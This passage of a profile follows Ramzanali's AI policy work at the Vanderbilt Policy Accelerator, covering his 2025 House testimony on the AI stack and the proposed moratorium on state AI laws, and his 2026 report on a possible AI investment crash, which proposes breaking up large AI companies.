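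Ramzanali is not among the speakers named in the White House's account. In her opening remarks, *OSTP Director Arati Prabhakar on Harnessing AI to Achieve America's Great Ambitions*, Prabhakar (2024) credited a team from across the government with putting the conference together. Ramzanali's involvement is a guess. He may have been deputy director for strategy by then, and an event involving so many agencies would have been a natural job for someone in that role.

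The conference created no program or budget for the seven goals, so the next administration had none to cancel. Agencies could pursue the goals only with money they already had or could get from Congress, which had just cut research spending. Ramzanali later worked on the funding problem at Vanderbilt, where he has argued for more public funding of AI research.

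## Directing AI policy at Vanderbilt since 2025

Ramzanali went from the White House to the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator (VPA), where he directs work on AI and technology policy. No announcement gives his starting date, but he started between late January 2025, when the Biden administration ended, and June 4, when he testified to Congress under his new title. He still held the job in May 2026, when he gave Washington Monthly the interview *Get Ready for the AI Crash* (2026).

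### The center he joined

Ganesh Sitaraman, a Vanderbilt law professor, founded and directs VPA. The center studies how laws long used for railroads, telephone networks and similar businesses could apply to AI. It also favors "public options", services a government runs alongside private ones, such as public libraries.

VPA had much of its AI agenda in place before Ramzanali arrived. Vanderbilt Law School's *VPA Helps to Chart the Future of AI Governance in Washington* describes the work VPA presented in fall 2023. Sitaraman and Tejas Narechania, a law professor at Berkeley, proposed regulating AI companies like utilities and creating a public alternative to those companies. VPA's polling found support in both parties for breaking up big AI companies and for a publicly run cloud computing system. Sitaraman's team briefed White House staff that fall, when Ramzanali was OSTP's chief of staff,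 though no source records him attending.

The center also looks for allies on the right. The advisory committee listed in Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Leadership and Staff* includes Oren Cass, who runs the conservative think tank American Compass, and Elizabeth Wilkins, who heads the progressive Roosevelt Institute. In August 2025 Ramzanali and Sitaraman published an article in Commonplace, American Compass's magazine, arguing against subsidies for data centers.

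### The AI stack

The June hearing was before the House communications and technology subcommittee, on which Eshoo had served. The other witnesses were executives from the chipmaker Nvidia and the wireless software company DeepSig, and Chip Pickering, a former Republican congressman who runs the trade association INCOMPAS.

In his written testimony, Ramzanali described AI as a stack of four layers. Applications, such as chatbots, are at the top. They run on models, which are large pieces of software that companies develop and operate in cloud computing data centers. The data centers depend on specialized chips. This description was already common, and Sitaraman had used it in 2023.

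Ramzanali argued that each layer has its own problems, many of which have familiar solutions. For example, once policymakers looked separately at how chips are designed, manufactured and packaged, they could see how much of the manufacturing was in Taiwan. Congress responded with the CHIPS and Science Act.

The stack also makes it easier to see when one company owns several layers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had about two-thirds of cloud computing revenue, and each also designed chips, developed models and controlled important applications. A startup building a model might therefore rent its computers from a competitor, which might also be one of its investors. Ramzanali said there were documented cases of cloud companies prioritizing large firms they had invested in over smaller startups when allocating computing power. He pointed to three remedies that Garry Tan, head of the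 startup investor Y Combinator, had supported before a Senate panel. Large platforms would have to give other companies' software access to their systems, make their products work with competitors' products, and stop favoring their own.

He also called for more public research funding. The federal government spent $3 billion on AI research in the 2024 fiscal year, and some experts wanted about ten times as much. China had announced a 10 percent increase in public research funding in 2024, while the United States cut its nondefense research by 10 percent. Ramzanali warned that immigration restrictions would make this worse. Of the eight researchers who introduced the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, six were immigrants and the other two were children of immigrants.

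The better argument for public research funding is that companies neglect some useful work, although Ramzanali presented such funding as a way to stay ahead of China. Even $30 billion a year would be small next to the $379 billion of capital investments that, by his later count, five technology companies made in 2025. Public money could achieve more on projects with little commercial appeal, such as the weather forecasts and new medicines that OSTP had promoted at AI Aspirations. At the hearing, he gave the example of software that translates emergency calls, which an official had told him could save up to six minutes.

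### Railroads and the Hepburn Act

Ramzanali looked to the railroads for a model of how Congress should regulate AI. Coal powered the railroads, which served factories, which made goods for consumers. He compared these layers to the AI stack, likening coal to chips, railroads to cloud computing, factories to AI models, and consumer goods to applications.

Railroads had grown with public land and money, and they often charged farmers more for a short trip than they charged large companies for a long one. Farmers began to organize in 1867 and persuaded several states to ban this kind of pricing. After courts struck down state laws, Congress passed a national ban in 1887 and created the Interstate Commerce Commission to enforce it.

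The next problem was that railroads owned coal businesses. By 1900 six railroad companies controlled 90 percent of the market for anthracite, a hard coal. In 1906 the Hepburn Act gave the commission more power and, in Ramzanali's account, required railroads to sell their coal holdings. William Hepburn, who wrote the bill, had chaired the House committee that was hearing Ramzanali's testimony. Later laws kept railroads out of steamboats and trucking.

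It was a clever choice for that audience, and it shows that Congress can regulate a powerful industry without stopping its growth. But the history is more complicated than he made it sound. In 1909 the Supreme Court read the coal provision narrowly and let railroads keep stock in coal companies. The state laws are also an awkward precedent for someone defending state regulation. In 1886 the Court ruled that states could not set rates for trips across state lines, partly because conflicting state rules would burden national commerce, which is much the same argument Pickering was making about AI.

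### The moratorium on state AI laws

Two weeks before the hearing, the House had passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. Pickering supported the moratorium, and the official transcript, the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *AI in the Everyday* (2025), records his reasons. He said private companies were paying for the race with China and would invest more if they knew the rules. State legislators had introduced about 1,000 AI bills, he said, and startups, unlike large companies, could not afford to comply with 50 sets of rules.

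He also had two precedents. Congress stopped states from regulating the entry and rates of wireless companies in 1993, and it later imposed a three-year moratorium on internet taxes, which it extended and eventually made permanent. Pickering thought online commerce had grown much faster as a result.

Ramzanali replied that most of those 1,000 bills were irrelevant because the laws states had passed were modest. They required basic transparency, targeted scams and protected renters from software that helped landlords raise rents. Congress had followed the states on railroads with similar protections, whereas the House bill would remove protections without replacing them. When Representative Yvette Clarke asked about discrimination, he described a company whose résumé-screening software had rejected women for computer science jobs. New York City had a law against such bias in hiring.

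Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, correctly countered part of this by pointing out that the moratorium applied to laws aimed specifically at AI, so states could still enforce their general laws on fraud, civil rights and consumer protection. Ramzanali had himself told the committee that many existing laws already covered AI, so he went too far when he agreed, in a one-word answer, that the moratorium would wipe away the guardrails against misuse of Americans' data. His narrower objection holds up better, since a state that required companies to disclose their use of AI could not have enforced that requirement for a decade.

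The length of the proposed pause was the weakest part of Pickering's case. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, also wanted a single national standard, but he thought a ten-year pause made no sense if the matter was urgent. He said Congress should write the standard before its term ended. Pickering agreed that sooner was better and said a shorter pause would do.

On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the budget bill. Ramzanali was one of many opponents, including dozens of state attorneys general, and there is no evidence that his testimony changed a vote. In December 2025, President Trump revived the idea in another form by signing an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

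### AI as a "normal" technology

Ramzanali based his testimony on the claim, taken from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, that AI is a "normal" technology. They mean this as a description of AI today, a prediction about its future and advice on how society should respond. Ramzanali mostly used the advice. If AI is a normal technology, Congress can regulate it with tools it already has.

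Peters said he wished he understood what this meant for something so complex. Ramzanali answered that he meant Congress could learn from how it had handled earlier technologies, not that AI was weak. He said he expected AI to have important effects, especially in science.

Representative Jennifer McClellan, a Virginia Democrat who had spent 25 years in telecommunications, said that every industrial revolution had displaced workers, but that the one driven by AI might move too fast to retrain them or change what schools taught. She cited a prediction by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. Her time ran out before Ramzanali could respond.

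The hardest objection to his view is that a suitable tool can still arrive too late. Congress took twenty years to get from the farmers' first protests to the 1887 law, and nearly another twenty to reach the Hepburn Act. Ramzanali's next big project was partly an attempt to deal with this problem by preparing laws before a crisis, although the crisis he had in mind was financial.

### *After the AI Crash*

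In *After the AI Crash*, published in March 2026, Ramzanali (2026) argues that the AI industry has a "math problem". J.P. Morgan's analysts expected $5 trillion of investment in AI infrastructure over five years and estimated that the industry would need $650 billion in annual revenue to justify it. The consulting firm Bain put the required annual revenue at $2 trillion. In 2025, OpenAI earned only $13 billion and Anthropic $4 billion.

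That comparison somewhat overstates the gap because it leaves out what companies such as Google and Microsoft earn by adding AI to their existing products. Ramzanali mentions this income but considers it uncertain. Revenue was also growing quickly. He adds in a footnote that the two companies whose revenue he counted had each more recently reported revenue running at about $19 billion a year, though their combined total was still far below $650 billion.

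A crash would start when investors no longer expected good returns to come soon enough and withdrew their money or demanded lower prices. In the milder of Ramzanali's two scenarios, the damage stays mostly within the technology industry, as it did when the dot-com bubble burst in 2000. Companies stop building data centers, lay off workers and cut research, and retirement accounts lose value. In the worse one, losses spread through the financial system as they did in 2008.

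He thinks the worse outcome is possible because of how companies pay for the boom. He worries about circular investment, among other practices. Nvidia, for instance, invests in OpenAI, and OpenAI buys Nvidia's chips. This raises Nvidia's sales, but if OpenAI got into trouble, Nvidia could lose a customer and much of its investment at once.

His other main concern is hidden debt. Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl set up a separate company to borrow for a $27 billion data center in Louisiana, so the debt does not appear on Meta's balance sheet. Such loans often come from private credit funds, which disclose little. These funds invest money from pension funds and life insurers, so people who have never bought a technology stock could also lose money.

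Ramzanali told Washington Monthly that he had not assumed there was a bubble when he began the project, but became convinced as he went on. He did not predict a date.

### What Congress would do

Ramzanali opposes a bailout. If the government did help companies, he would want the public to get something in return, such as shares. He would ban circular investment if it helped cause the crash, require companies to disclose how they finance data centers, and stop states and cities from subsidizing them. He also wants prosecutors to pursue any fraud, though he says there is no evidence of criminal fraud so far.

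Bankrupt companies might sell data centers cheaply, and governments could buy them to build a public cloud, perhaps through the National AI Research Resource. This would give researchers computing power that Congress has been slow to fund. However, AI chips age quickly, so a public agency could end up with expensive buildings full of outdated equipment.

Ramzanali would rather support people who lose their jobs with larger, longer-lasting unemployment benefits than with a universal basic income. He told Washington Monthly that a monthly check of $2,000 or $3,000 would not go far for someone used to earning $100,000 a year, and that the government already knows how to run unemployment insurance. He had argued against relying on a basic income as early as 2018, in Harvard's Kennedy School Review. He also proposes a digital version of the Works Progress Administration, the New Deal agency that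 hired millions of unemployed people. It would put programmers and designers to work for governments that need them.

This part of the report comes closest to answering McClellan, but it misstates the prediction she cited. Ramzanali writes that Amodei expects AI to cut half of today's jobs, but Amodei was talking only about entry-level white-collar jobs. Ramzanali then suggests that losses near that level could leave the labor market worse than in 1933, when a quarter of workers were unemployed, though Amodei's range for unemployment went no higher than 20 percent. Ramzanali concedes that unemployment on the scale Amodei fears might need policies beyond those in the report.

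The most radical proposal is a "Glass-Steagall for AI", named after the 1933 law that separated ordinary banks from investment banks. It would bar companies that make AI models, or software that uses AI, from owning data centers or chip businesses. Alphabet would have to sell Google Cloud, Microsoft would spin off its cloud business, and Amazon would split in two. The separated companies could still buy services from one another. Ramzanali thinks that independent cloud companies would be less willing to subsidize risky AI development, and that AI developers would have to persuade outside investors that their plans made sense.

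He proposed a stricter version, with separate companies for chips, cloud computing, models and applications, in his October 2025 TIME article, *We Need to Break Up Big AI Before It Breaks Us*. In the report he is more cautious, saying it may be too early to separate models from applications because products such as ChatGPT develop along with the models they run on.

Even the milder version has problems. Almost any large company now writes software that uses AI, so his wording of the ban could cover a bank with its own data center. The split could also make the industry more fragile in one respect, because an independent developer would need more outside money than Google, which can pay for much of its AI work from its profits. Risky outside financing is Ramzanali's original concern. The banking precedent is also disputed. Lehman Brothers, whose collapse set off the worst of the 2008 crisis,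 was an investment bank that Glass-Steagall would not have broken up.

His proposals for utility-style rules are easier to defend, since they address the favoritism he described to Congress. Cloud companies and model developers would have to treat customers equally and make their products easier to combine with competitors' products. He had worked on these ideas in two earlier VPA papers, *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025) and *AI Neutrality* (2026), the second with Akhil Rajan.

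A new federal agency would enforce the rules. Ramzanali had been interested in such an agency for years, and the report cites his 2021 Harvard master's thesis, *Toward a Privacy Agency*. The date suggests that he finished his degree while working for Eshoo. The thesis is also the best evidence that he cared about the Digital Privacy Agency in her Online Privacy Act, whether or not he drafted that part of the bill. His last proposals are to ban surveillance advertising and the use of personal data to set individual prices and wages. For the advertising ban, he cites the bill that Eshoo first introduced while he was on her staff.

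Much of this agenda is therefore older than the bubble. VPA was already promoting a public cloud, utility rules and breakups in 2023, when few people were worried about data center debt. A skeptic could fairly say that Ramzanali has found a new reason for policies he already wanted. He is open about seeing a crisis as an opportunity, and Hendrix (2026) introduced him in those terms on the podcast *What to Do If the AI Bubble Bursts*. Ramzanali's defense is that Congress rushed the Dodd-Frank Act, its main reform after the 2008 financial crisis, and that the biggest banks are now larger than before the crisis. He would rather Congress debated his proposals now, and says passing them early might even prevent a crash.

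According to Vanderbilt Law School, he also discussed the report at a VPA event, after appearances by Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. Blackburn had led the effort to remove the state moratorium from the Senate bill, but at the event she called for "one AI rulebook" for the whole country, which is closer to what Pickering had wanted.
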